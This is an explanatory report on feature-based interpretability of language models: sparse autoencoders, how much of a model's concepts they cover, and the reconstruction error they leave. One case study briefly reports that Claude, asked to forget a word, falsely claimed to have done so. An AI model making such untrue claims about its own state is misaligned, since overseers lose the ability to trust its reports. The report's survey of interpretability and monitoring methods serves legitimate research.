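# The limits of feature-based interpretability: coverage, cost, and the gap between what a model represents and what it uses

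## What are a model's features, and how are they recovered?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. Its designers specify how it learns, and training sets its billions of numerical weights. Interpretability is the study of what such a network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Feature-based interpretability, a large branch of the field, tries to break the network's internal activity into many units, each standing for one thing a person could name, such as a city, a programming error, or flattery. If this worked completely, researchers could tell what a model was representing at any moment and monitor the units that matter for safety, such as those for deception.

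Researchers can now recover millions of these units, but they have run into three limits. The units cover only part of what a large model has learned, recovering a complete set might take more computing than training the model did, and researchers can know what a unit represents without knowing how the model uses it.

### Activations, layers and neurons

Models such as Claude and ChatGPT are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which mostly carries information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Both work by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the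 field, write the vector at layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention module has added its part. This running sum is the residual stream. The numbers it holds for one token in one text are that token's activations at that layer, and whatever an early layer passes on to a later one travels in them.

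Neurons are the natural first place to look for a model's features. They are the individual numbers inside an MLP that a nonlinear function acts on one by one. A common choice of function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Some neurons have a clear meaning, such as the curve detectors in image classifiers, but this seems to be rare in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

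Individual coordinates of the residual stream are no better, because to a first approximation nothing in the architecture distinguishes them from other directions, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition*. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have the same model in different coordinates.

### Superposition

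Elhage and colleagues proposed that a network represents features as directions, and that it uses more directions than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that are *almost* perpendicular grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store far more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly, which they called superposition. A neuron in such a network has to be polysemantic, because many feature directions point partly along its axis.

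*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates superposition with three features in a plane. Each feature is an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the inner products of the resulting vector with the three arrows are 2, −1 and −1. A ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, leaving 2, 0 and 0, which are the original strengths. Two dimensions can therefore hold three features without loss when only one is present at a time.

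If the first two features are both present with strength 2, the readings are 1, 1 and −2, so after the ReLU both features appear at half their true strength. If all three are present with equal strength, the arrows cancel to zero, and no method could distinguish that input from one with none of the features.

So the scheme is useful when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Text seems to suit it, since a sentence about a bridge is rarely also about lithium or Python loops. Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network two dimensions in which to store five features of differing importance, and it stored more of them as they became sparser. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in opposed pairs. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

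It is less certain that large language models use superposition. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it because, as Shi and colleagues point out, rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees can make two neurons each respond to both features, even though the features remain perpendicular. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis. They say the same of the assumption it rests on, that features are straight directions, and cite several representations that fit this assumption badly. Most of the tools described below assume both superposition and straight directions.

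### The sparse autoencoder

If the hypothesis is right, an activation vector is a weighted sum of unknown directions with unknown weights, nearly all of them zero. Finding the directions and weights together is called dictionary learning, an old problem in signal processing and the neuroscience of vision. For language models, researchers usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network they train on the activations of the model under study while that model stays fixed.

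Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set it up as follows. Let x be an activation vector with D numbers, rescaled so that its squared length averages D. The encoder computes one number for each of F latents, where F is the width of the dictionary and is usually much larger than D:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i)$$

Each latent compares x with its own learned template, adds a learned offset, and stays at zero unless the result is positive. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from the latents that are active. Each has a direction $W^{dec}_i$, and the rebuilt vector is their weighted sum plus a constant:

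$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W^{dec}_i\|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the other is the sparsity penalty. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more latents than dimensions could copy x perfectly and explain nothing. Each active latent adds to the penalty, so training favours directions that recur across many texts and allow x to be reconstructed from fewer active latents.

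The penalty is meant to reduce the number of active latents, but it adds up the sizes of their activations because a plain count has a slope of zero almost everywhere and so can't guide training. It also multiplies each activation by the length of the latent's direction. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening all the directions to compensate, without making the autoencoder any sparser.

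A penalty on size makes the latents weaker than they should be, an effect called shrinkage. TopK autoencoders avoid this by fixing the number of active latents at k. The encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tested this method on activations from GPT-2 small and GPT-4. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each latent.

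Any of these can end training with dead latents, which never activate on a large sample of text, usually 10 million tokens. In the TopK runs, adding an auxiliary term called AuxK to the training loss removed almost all of them.

### How a latent gets its description

Training produces a list of numbered directions without labels. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which that latent is most active (Templeton and colleagues print a few examples from the top 20). A language model then writes a short summary of what such passages share. For latent number 31,164,353, the passages were about the Golden Gate Bridge.

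The summary is a hypothesis. One way to test it is to have a language model predict, from the summary alone, how active the latent will be on passages the model has not seen. When Claude 3 Opus wrote the summaries and made the predictions, 100 randomly chosen latents scored significantly better on average than 100 randomly chosen neurons. Most latents also did not duplicate individual neurons. For 82% of those sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

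In another test, Claude 3 Opus graded about 1,000 activations of a latent from 0 (irrelevant to the description) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations of the bridge latent matched its description well, while weak ones tended to occur on text about other bridges and San Francisco landmarks.

These grades show that the concept is present when the latent is active. Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring whether the latent is active every time the concept is present. They had no systematic method, but they tested the bridge latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it fired each time.

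The first interpretation of a latent can also be wrong. One latent fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, which suggested that it detected typos. But it did not fire on the same typo in English prose, and it did fire on division by zero, so the researchers changed the description to "errors in code". Even then, they suspected that other latents covered other kinds of error.

### Concept, feature, latent

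Much of the dispute over this research concerns three terms that the literature often uses interchangeably. A *concept* is something a person can name, such as a chemical element or lying, which a model may have learned. A *feature* is a unit of the model's own internal representation, usually assumed to be a direction in its activation space. A *latent* is one unit of a trained autoencoder, and is at most a candidate for a feature. Templeton and colleagues call their latents "features" throughout, a common usage that makes it easy to assume, without evidence, that the latents are features of the model.

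Concepts, features and latents don't always match one to one. A model may represent a concept for which the dictionary has no latent. New York City, for instance, could be represented by two latents active together, one for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. One concept may also have many latents. For example, San Francisco had one latent in the smallest Claude dictionary and eleven in the largest. A latent may group or divide things differently from the model. A feature may also match no human concept. Elhage and colleagues gave the example of a chemical structure that a protein-folding network relies on but no chemist has yet understood.

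The field has no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three and leaned towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron", while admitting that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activity predict the concept and also make a causal difference to it, so a latent with an excellent description has met only the first requirement.

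### The Claude 3 Sonnet study

By early 2024 researchers had shown that sparse autoencoders worked on small models, but they didn't yet know whether they would work on a large one. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model at the time. Their study, published on Anthropic's site in May 2024 and on arXiv two years later, remains the standard reference case.

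They worked on the residual stream at one layer, halfway through the model. The residual stream is smaller than the MLP layers and therefore cheaper to work on, and they expected abstract features to be there. The training text resembled part of the model's pretraining data and contained no images and no conversations in the chat format. They trained three dictionaries:

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Alive (approximate) |
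|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In each dictionary, fewer than 300 of the millions of possible latents were active on an average token. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so up to 35% may be unexplained. Returns diminished as the dictionary grew, because a larger share of its latents were dead. Going from 4 to 34 million latents made the dictionary about eight times as wide but gave only about four times as many live latents. The team expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead latents.

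Many of the live latents were impressive. The one for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to mentions of the bridge in Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the team set the latent's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

### The three limits in their original wording

Anthropic's post announcing these results describes the recovered features as "a small subset of all the concepts learned by the model during training". Templeton and colleagues thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short" of a full set of features, even within the one layer they studied. They had no estimate of the total, and doubted whether "all the features" was the right way to frame the goal. Their most concrete evidence was about missing concepts. For example, the model could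 list the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only some of them.

Anthropic wrote that the computation needed to find a full set of features "would vastly exceed the compute used to train the model in the first place". The paper is slightly more cautious, saying that this is likely if the methods of the time are used to find the features of every layer. It also calls for much more efficient methods. Neither text supports the claim with a calculation, and outsiders cannot check it directly because Anthropic did not disclose the model's size.

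Anthropic writes in the post that "Understanding the representations the model uses doesn't tell us how it uses them", and that the circuits, the connections through which features act on one another and on the output, still need to be found. Earlier in the post, Anthropic takes the steering experiments as a sign that the features are probably a faithful part of how the model represents the world and uses those representations. The two statements are in slight tension, but they are compatible if the earlier one is read modestly. Forcing a latent to ten times its maximum shows that the output can depend on that direction, but not what the direction contributes at ordinary strength or by what route. The team acknowledges in the paper's abstract that it lacked rigorous methods for judging whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

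The set of tools has since grown. The survey by Barez and colleagues still gives sparse autoencoders a central place, but it also lists transcoders, which approximate what a layer computes, and crosscoders, which are used to find features spread over several layers. It also covers older methods that need no dictionary, such as probes (simple classifiers for a property chosen in advance) and steering vectors, and "lenses" that translate an intermediate activation into words.

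The newest family of methods uses explainer models, which are language models that researchers fine-tune to describe another model's activations in plain language, usually starting from a copy of that model. Results so far are mixed. In a 2026 test by Karvonen and colleagues, cited in the survey, AI agents with activation-reading tools were no better at predicting how a model would behave in different circumstances than agents with only the transcript.

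## Do the recovered features cover the concepts a model has learned?

Coverage is the share of a model's learned concepts for which a dictionary has a latent. Nobody can calculate it directly for a language model, because nobody has a list of everything the model has learned. Researchers can instead pick concepts that tests show the model has learned and count how many have a latent, but the result may not hold for other concepts.

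### The London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues ran such a test on Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet then described what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether any description singled out the concept as the most important thing the latent fires on. A description like "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, but it would just pass if "especially" replaced "such as".

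When asked, the model could list all 32 London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But the dictionary with 34 million latents had latents for about 60% of the boroughs.

This procedure can understate or overstate coverage. The rater would have counted a borough's latent as missing if it was the sixth most active or had a poor description. A pass shows only that the latent responds to one short prompt, and the latent may not activate on other mentions of the same borough (a known fault of these dictionaries, discussed in a later section). Also, although the model must know the boroughs to list them, it may not have a separate direction for each one at the middle layer.

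The 60% is therefore a rough figure for one small category, and there is no reason to treat it as an estimate for the whole dictionary. The figure is probably lower for more detailed knowledge, because a dictionary without a latent for a borough is unlikely to have one for each street in it.

### Rare concepts are the ones that go missing

To find out which concepts get a latent, Templeton and colleagues repeated the test on chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables), with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts with one-word names that have few other meanings, aiming for a mix of common and rare ones. They counted how often each name occurred in text resembling the autoencoder's training data. The count was crude, since a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal.

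Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a latent, and elements that it mentioned rarely or never did not. Larger dictionaries reached rarer concepts, and the frequency at which latents started to appear was similar in all four categories. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of its own latent at a frequency slightly below

$$f_{50\%} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

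where $N_{\text{alive}}$ is the number of live latents. That is about one mention in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary, one in 2.7 million for the middle one, and one in 12 million for the largest. When the team multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the results for the three dictionaries fell on roughly the same S-shaped curve.

Suppose, then, that a concept occurs once in a billion tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need something like a billion live latents to have an even chance of including it, about 80 times as many as the largest Claude dictionary had. If 65% of the latents were dead again, the dictionary would have to be nearly three billion wide. A concept this rare can still be one the model knows. A training set of ten trillion tokens would mention it about ten thousand times. (What a dictionary of that size would cost is a question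 for a later section.)

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule is connected to Zipf's law, the observation that the nth most common item in a collection tends to occur about 1/n times as often as the most common one. If a dictionary with N live latents covers roughly the N most common concepts, its coverage should stop at a frequency proportional to 1/N. There would then be no obvious size at which a dictionary is large enough, because each tenfold increase would extend its coverage to concepts about ten times rarer.

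A latent is usually counted as dead if it doesn't activate on a sample of 10 million tokens. But a working latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would also fail to activate on about 99% of such samples, so researchers would need a much larger sample to tell it from a dead one. The cutoff can also affect training. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, latents that hadn't activated for 10 million tokens received extra updates from the auxiliary loss, which made one activation in 10 million tokens a rough lower limit on how often a latent could activate.

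It is also unclear whether a concept's chance of getting a latent depends on its frequency in the autoencoder's training data or in the model's. The study can't separate the two because the datasets closely resembled each other. If the autoencoder's data matters, researchers interested in virology could obtain latents for its rarer concepts from a dictionary of ordinary size by training the autoencoder on text full of virology. This would help less if the model's data matters, perhaps because the model represents rare concepts more weakly.

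### Board games

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, looked for a setting where they could list in advance what a model should have learned. They used two small transformers with 8 layers and 512 dimensions. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, in which players capture each other's discs on an 8-by-8 board. The training data contained only lists of moves, not board positions.

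The chess model still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be very hard without keeping track of the pieces. Linear probes can also read the position from the activations almost perfectly. So the researchers knew that the models had learned facts such as "there is a knight on f3", and that these facts could be read along linear directions. There are 768 such facts for chess (64 squares × 12 types of piece) and 128 for Othello (64 squares × 2 disc colours).

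For each fact, the team looked for the latent that worked best as a detector of it. They treated a latent as "on" when its activation exceeded some fraction of its maximum, and scored it with F1, a standard measure that combines precision P (how often the fact is true when the latent is on) with recall R (how often the latent is on when the fact is true):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

They defined coverage as the average of these best scores over all the facts, which differs from the share of concepts with a latent. A coverage of 0.5 could mean that half the facts have perfect detectors and the other half have none, or that every fact has a mediocre one. For instance, a latent that is on in only a third of the positions with a knight on f3, and in no other positions, has a precision of 1 and a recall of ⅓, so its F1 is 0.5.

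A separate measure, board reconstruction, allowed latents to work together. The team collected every latent that was at least 95% precise for some fact, predicted that the fact was true whenever any of its latents was on, and compared the resulting board with the real one. The best scores were as follows:

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
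|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Dictionary, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The dictionaries captured some of what the models had learned, since dictionaries trained on a model with random weights did far worse. But single latents were poor detectors of individual facts. Much of the information was spread over several latents, each precise but active on only some of the relevant positions, and some was missing even when the latents were combined.

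A shortage of latents can't fully explain the incomplete coverage. The dictionaries had 4,096 or 8,192 latents, at least five times the number of chess facts, although many of those latents responded to surface properties of the move list. The wider dictionaries did cover more facts. An earlier report by Robert Aizi found only 9 of 180 board-state features in an Othello model, but that number depends heavily on how closely a latent must match a feature to count.

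It is unclear how far these numbers carry over to a frontier model, because the models tested are tiny and a board position is much more clearly defined than knowledge of history or chemistry. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the results generalise, and say that comparable measures for natural language remain a significant challenge. It still seems likely that a dictionary for a frontier model can contain most of the information about a concept without having one good latent for it.

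### Sixty-one tasks for GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* takes a similar approach with ordinary language models. It uses 61 yes-or-no classification tasks for properties that the researchers expected a good dictionary to pick up. These include whether a product review is positive, which of nine European languages a passage is in, whether a person is a politician or an athlete, and whether the text contains a phrase such as "magnetic field". Some tasks are more demanding, such as those on ethics and common sense.

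For each task, they fitted a small classifier to every latent separately. The classifier saw only the one number $z_i$ for that latent and estimated the probability of a "yes" as

$$p = \sigma(w z_i + b)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and w and b are fitted to the data. They recorded the lowest prediction loss that any latent achieved, and averaged it over the 61 tasks. Here $z_i$ is the latent's value *before* the TopK step sets most latents to zero, so a latent could do well even on text where it would not have been among the active ones.

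Dictionaries with more latents generally scored better. The score also improved during training, although the autoencoder never saw the labels. For the dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4, the improvement began only after about 10 billion of its 40 billion training tokens. The latents also beat the individual coordinates of the residual stream, though this comparison somewhat favours the latents, since the best match for each task is chosen from 16 million latents but only a few thousand coordinates.

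GPT-4 was a frontier model at the time, so this evidence is more directly relevant than the board-game results. But the score doesn't measure how much of GPT-4 the dictionary covers. It is an average loss with no cutoff at which a concept counts as found, so it is mainly useful for comparing dictionaries. The paper also acknowledges that the metric rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

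Scores like this also call for caution because a dictionary's latents can predict a concept fairly well even when the dictionary has learned little about how the model represents it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on the open model Gemma-2-2B while holding the latents' directions, or the patterns that activate them, at or near random values. These dictionaries scored 0.69 on a different benchmark that also tests whether latents track named concepts, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

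### Synthetic features

Researchers can know all the features only if they made them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gives this as its reason for testing benchmarks on synthetic activations, where researchers can compute a dictionary's true quality.

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time, with varying strengths. They then trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. Researchers working on real models don't have this advantage, because they don't know how many directions there are or how many are active at once.

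In the first experiment, every feature was equally common. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features, while three other leading designs recovered almost none. One of these, BatchTopK, fixes the number of active latents over a batch of inputs instead of for each input. Only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a BatchTopK latent pointing roughly the same way (a cosine similarity above 0.8). The three designs still accounted for about 67% of the variance.

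The second experiment used more realistic feature frequencies, ranging from 1 input in 16 to fewer than 1 in 300,000. TopK now recovered 43% of the features and the other designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Templeton and colleagues found the same pattern with chemical elements and cities, but here it appeared even though the dictionary had enough latents for every feature. As a rough comparison, if the rule from Claude applied here, about half of the features would be common enough to have at least an even chance of being recovered. TopK came fairly close to that share, while the other designs fell far short.

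All four designs accounted for about 71% of the variance in this experiment. The corresponding figure for the Claude dictionaries was at least 65%. Such a figure can't rule out that the Claude dictionaries missed most of the model's features, though it doesn't show that they did.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and messier test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Most of the features form trees, in which a specific feature (the paper's example is "golden retriever") can be active only when its parent ("dog") is active. Some features also tend to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training dictionaries of only 4,096 latents because, they argue, real dictionaries always have fewer latents than the model has features. At that width, even a flawless dictionary could have a separate latent for only a quarter of the features.

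None of the designs tested was perfect. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train a series of nested dictionaries so that general concepts come first, matched the true features best but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their active latents one after another, reconstructed the activations well, but they did so by exploiting the noise that overlapping directions create rather than by learning the true features.

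Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. It assumes that features are straight directions, so a design that fails is unlikely to work on a real model, and one that passes could still fail if real features are more complicated. The percentages from such tests shouldn't be applied to real models. In the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, changing how common the features were lowered TopK's score from 99.9% to 43%, and nobody knows how common each feature is in a frontier model.

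### Can several latents stand in for a missing one?

The main reply to the borough result is that a concept does not need its own latent. Templeton and colleagues themselves note that two broader latents may together specify New York City. A borough without its own latent might likewise be represented by a combination, such as "London borough", "south of the river" and a few others. Counting only dedicated latents would then understate how many concepts the dictionary covers.

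The chess and Othello results support this reply. Single latents scored about 0.5, but simple rules that drew on many latents recovered most of the board. The support is imperfect because those rules used latents as alternatives (any one of them was enough to predict the piece), whereas the New York example needs two latents to be active at once. Still, in both cases the information is present, but a search for one latent per concept misses it.

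The reply can also be true in two ways that the borough test can't distinguish. Claude may have no separate direction for New York City and represent it as a large non-capital city in New York State, in which case nothing is missing from the dictionary. Or Claude may have a separate direction, which the dictionary approximates with two broader latents because that leaves a latent free for something else. In that case the dictionary has missed a feature, even though someone could still work out the concept from the two latents.

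A classifier given only the reconstructed activations could test whether the information survives. If combinations of latents identify the boroughs without their own latents, the classifier should be able to tell Camden from Islington. If both boroughs are reconstructed as the same mixture of "inner London" and "north London", the information that distinguishes them has been lost.

Even where the reply holds, the dictionary is harder to use when a concept is represented only by a combination of latents. Someone monitoring a concept that has its own latent can watch one number. Otherwise, they have to find the combination first, and 12 million live latents form about 70 trillion possible pairs. They could narrow the search by running examples of the concept through the model, but this requires having thought of the concept already, and a probe trained on the same examples may be simpler.

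### Concepts that nobody thought to list

Every test on a trained model so far starts from a list that people wrote. The boroughs, the elements, the 768 chess facts and the 61 tasks are all things that someone knew to look for. The frequency study was narrower, because it needed concepts with one-word names that could be counted in text. Abstract concepts such as "biding one's time" or "a promise the speaker doesn't mean to keep" can't be counted that way, so it is unclear whether the 1/N rule holds for them. Many of the concepts relevant to safety are abstract.

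A list can also be wrong about how the model divides things up. Researchers first assumed that a model trained on Othello would represent each disc as black or white, but it represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A coverage test based on black and white would have given a low score to a dictionary that had found the model's actual features. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by using only activations from just before White's move, when the discs of the player about to move are always the white ones. They could do this because earlier work had discovered the mistake, but nobody has done the equivalent work for most of what a large language model knows.

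Dictionaries have an advantage over lists here, because training one doesn't require anyone to name the concepts in advance. In one case study, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and it falsely claimed to have done so. They looked at which latents were active just before the answer and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas, which they say they might not have predicted. So a dictionary can turn up concepts that nobody had listed, but it doesn't show how many others it has missed.

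Nobody knows how many concepts a model has learned, so a count of recovered concepts can't be turned into a percentage. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method could be applied to two separately trained dictionaries, but it would underestimate the total. It assumes that every fish is about equally easy to catch, whereas dictionaries tend to find the same common concepts and miss the same rare ones, which would inflate the overlap.

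The part of each activation that the latents fail to reconstruct provides evidence about missing features without requiring a list of concepts.

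## What is in the part of the activations that the features leave out?

The reconstruction error for an activation vector x is the difference between x and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$e(x) = x - \hat{x}$$

The error is a vector in the same space as the activation, and researchers can compute it for every token. They usually summarise it as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides the average squared length of the error by what it would be if one always guessed the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

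$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries left at most 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the unexplained part consists of undiscovered features, noise, or errors introduced by the autoencoder.

### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Researchers often call the reconstruction error "dark matter", but Chris Olah, one of the researchers on the Claude 3 Sonnet study, introduced the phrase for features so rare that dictionary learning may never find them. His note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) used San Francisco as an example. The largest dictionary had latents for some of the city's neighbourhoods, but Claude's knowledge also covered small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah assumed at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which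 suggested at least a hundred times more features than the dictionary had found. He thought these rare features might be the vast majority, though less important because they seldom occur.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" to mean the reconstruction error, which is now the usual meaning. This overlaps less than one might expect with the other meaning, the features that a dictionary misses. A feature that is active on one token in a billion can add to the error only on that token. A million such features would together affect about one token in a thousand, so a dictionary could miss all of them with hardly any change in its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

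Rare features could still matter collectively. If feature frequencies follow Zipf's law, as Templeton and colleagues speculate, then the features ranked from 10 million to 100 million are active as many times in total as those ranked from 1 million to 10 million.

### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues tested whether the error has any regular structure. They took about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 (in two sizes) and Llama 3.1 8B, which are openly available models with openly available dictionaries. For each dictionary they fitted two linear regressions, one for the whole error vector and one for its squared length:

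$$e(x) \approx Bx + c \qquad\qquad \|e(x)\|^2 \approx a \cdot x + c'$$

They fitted these on 150,000 activations and measured R² on the rest, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Across dictionaries, R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 for the error vector and from 0.70 to 0.95 for its squared length.

It is surprising that a linear map of x can predict much of the autoencoder's error, because the autoencoder receives x as its input and is trained to make that error small. If the map can do this, the autoencoder is consistently failing to rebuild certain parts of the activation space. But the prediction doesn't identify any features, since the map's matrix B can mix every coordinate of x. The R² for the vector is an average over coordinates, and Shi and colleagues warn that it isn't necessarily the share of the total error that the regression explains. Engels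 and colleagues' claim in their abstract that about half of the error is predictable is therefore only a rough summary.

The predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries became wider. The rest of the error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers that the team studied most closely, as long as the number of active latents was the same. Larger dictionaries did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

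### What the error could contain

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues assume that only some of what the model represents takes the form of sparse, straight directions, and that the dictionary has learned the m most common of these. The error then has three terms:

$$e(x) = \sum_{i>m} w_i y_i \;+\; \mathrm{Dense}(x) \;+\; \sum_{i\le m} \left(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is a feature's direction, $w_i$ is its strength, and the hats mark the dictionary's estimates. The terms stand for features that the dictionary hasn't learned, structure that no sparse code captures well, and errors in the dictionary's estimates of the features it has learned. Shrinkage is one such error, in which $\hat{w}_i$ is too low.

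The best evidence for **unlearned features** is that the predictable part shrinks as the dictionary grows. A further test is how well a linear probe can predict a vector's squared length from the vector itself. If all features are perpendicular and each has a fixed strength $s_i$ when present, then each present feature adds $s_i^2$ to the squared length. A probe that gives each feature's direction a weight of $s_i$ also outputs $s_i^2$ for each present feature, so its prediction is exact. Real features don't meet these conditions perfectly, but the prediction should still be good for a vector made of sparse, nearly perpendicular features. It was almost perfect for the activations themselves, and notably worse for the remainder than for the predictable part.

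The team also trained new autoencoders on each part. The new autoencoders left 54% of the variance unexplained in the predictable part and 59% in the remainder, and the latents from the predictable part were about five percentage points more interpretable. All these differences are in the same direction, but five points is a small gap if one part consists mainly of features and the other doesn't.

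The features may leave out **dense structure**, which could be noise or information that a few straight directions capture badly, such as curved features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives indirect evidence for this. Reconstruction error fell as a power of the dictionary's width, but the curve fitted substantially better with a constant added, which suggests that some error would remain at any width. The researchers had been unsure whether to expect a constant, and suggested that the activations might contain unstructured noise.

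As a control, they trained autoencoders on pure Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions. The error scaled as dictionary width to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of similar dimensionality. At those rates, halving the error takes a dictionary about 14 times wider for GPT-2 and about 34 million times wider for noise. A noise-like component would therefore look like a constant over any testable range of widths. This shows that noise could produce the constant, but not that GPT-4's activations contain noise.

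**Shrinkage.** Consider a single latent with a direction of length 1, a true strength of a, and a sparsity penalty of λ per unit of activation. Training then minimises

$$(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$$

and the best activation is $f = a - \lambda/2$. The latent is too weak by λ/2 however strong the feature is, and if a is below λ/2 it doesn't activate at all. To detect this in real dictionaries, the OpenAI team kept the same latents active and refitted only their strengths. The strengths rose on average in dictionaries trained with the penalty, but not in TopK dictionaries. Since the constant term also appears with TopK, shrinkage from the penalty can't be its cause.

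Reconstructions from the Gemma dictionaries were about 10% shorter than the original activations, so Engels and colleagues checked whether their regression was merely undoing shrinkage. If it were, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation x, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but the similarity was about 0.5. The 10% is also weak evidence of shrinkage. By Pythagoras' theorem, a reconstruction with every feature strength correct would still be 10% shorter if it left out a part, perpendicular to the reconstruction, that held 19% of the activation's squared length.

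The autoencoder can introduce error of its own when its encoder misreads features that overlap. In the earlier example of three arrows in a plane, the encoder gave a reading of 1 for each of two features that were both present at strength 2. Engels and colleagues suspect that the remainder is mostly error of this kind. They tested their method on artificial activations made from a dictionary's own latents. They added noise either to the activations, to imitate dense structure, or to the autoencoder's output, to imitate introduced error. Their estimates of the two closely followed the amounts of noise, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed on artificial activations made from random directions, so it seems to work only if the model's true features resemble the latents already found.

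One result doesn't fit this explanation well. The team replaced the encoder with a slower procedure that searches for a better combination of latents for each activation. This lowered the unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the remainder almost unchanged. If misreadings by the encoder caused most of the remainder, this procedure should have reduced it. The learned directions may be at fault instead, or some of the remainder may be dense structure after all.

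### Is there a floor that no dictionary can get below?

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to dictionaries of different widths with about 60 active latents per token. Shi and colleagues give it as

$$\mathrm{FVU}(n) \approx 0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

where n is the width. This gives 0.31 for a dictionary with 16,384 latents and 0.25 for one with 131,072. Each halving of the distance to the floor takes a dictionary about nine times wider, and if the curve continued forever, 18.6% of the variance would remain unexplained at any width.

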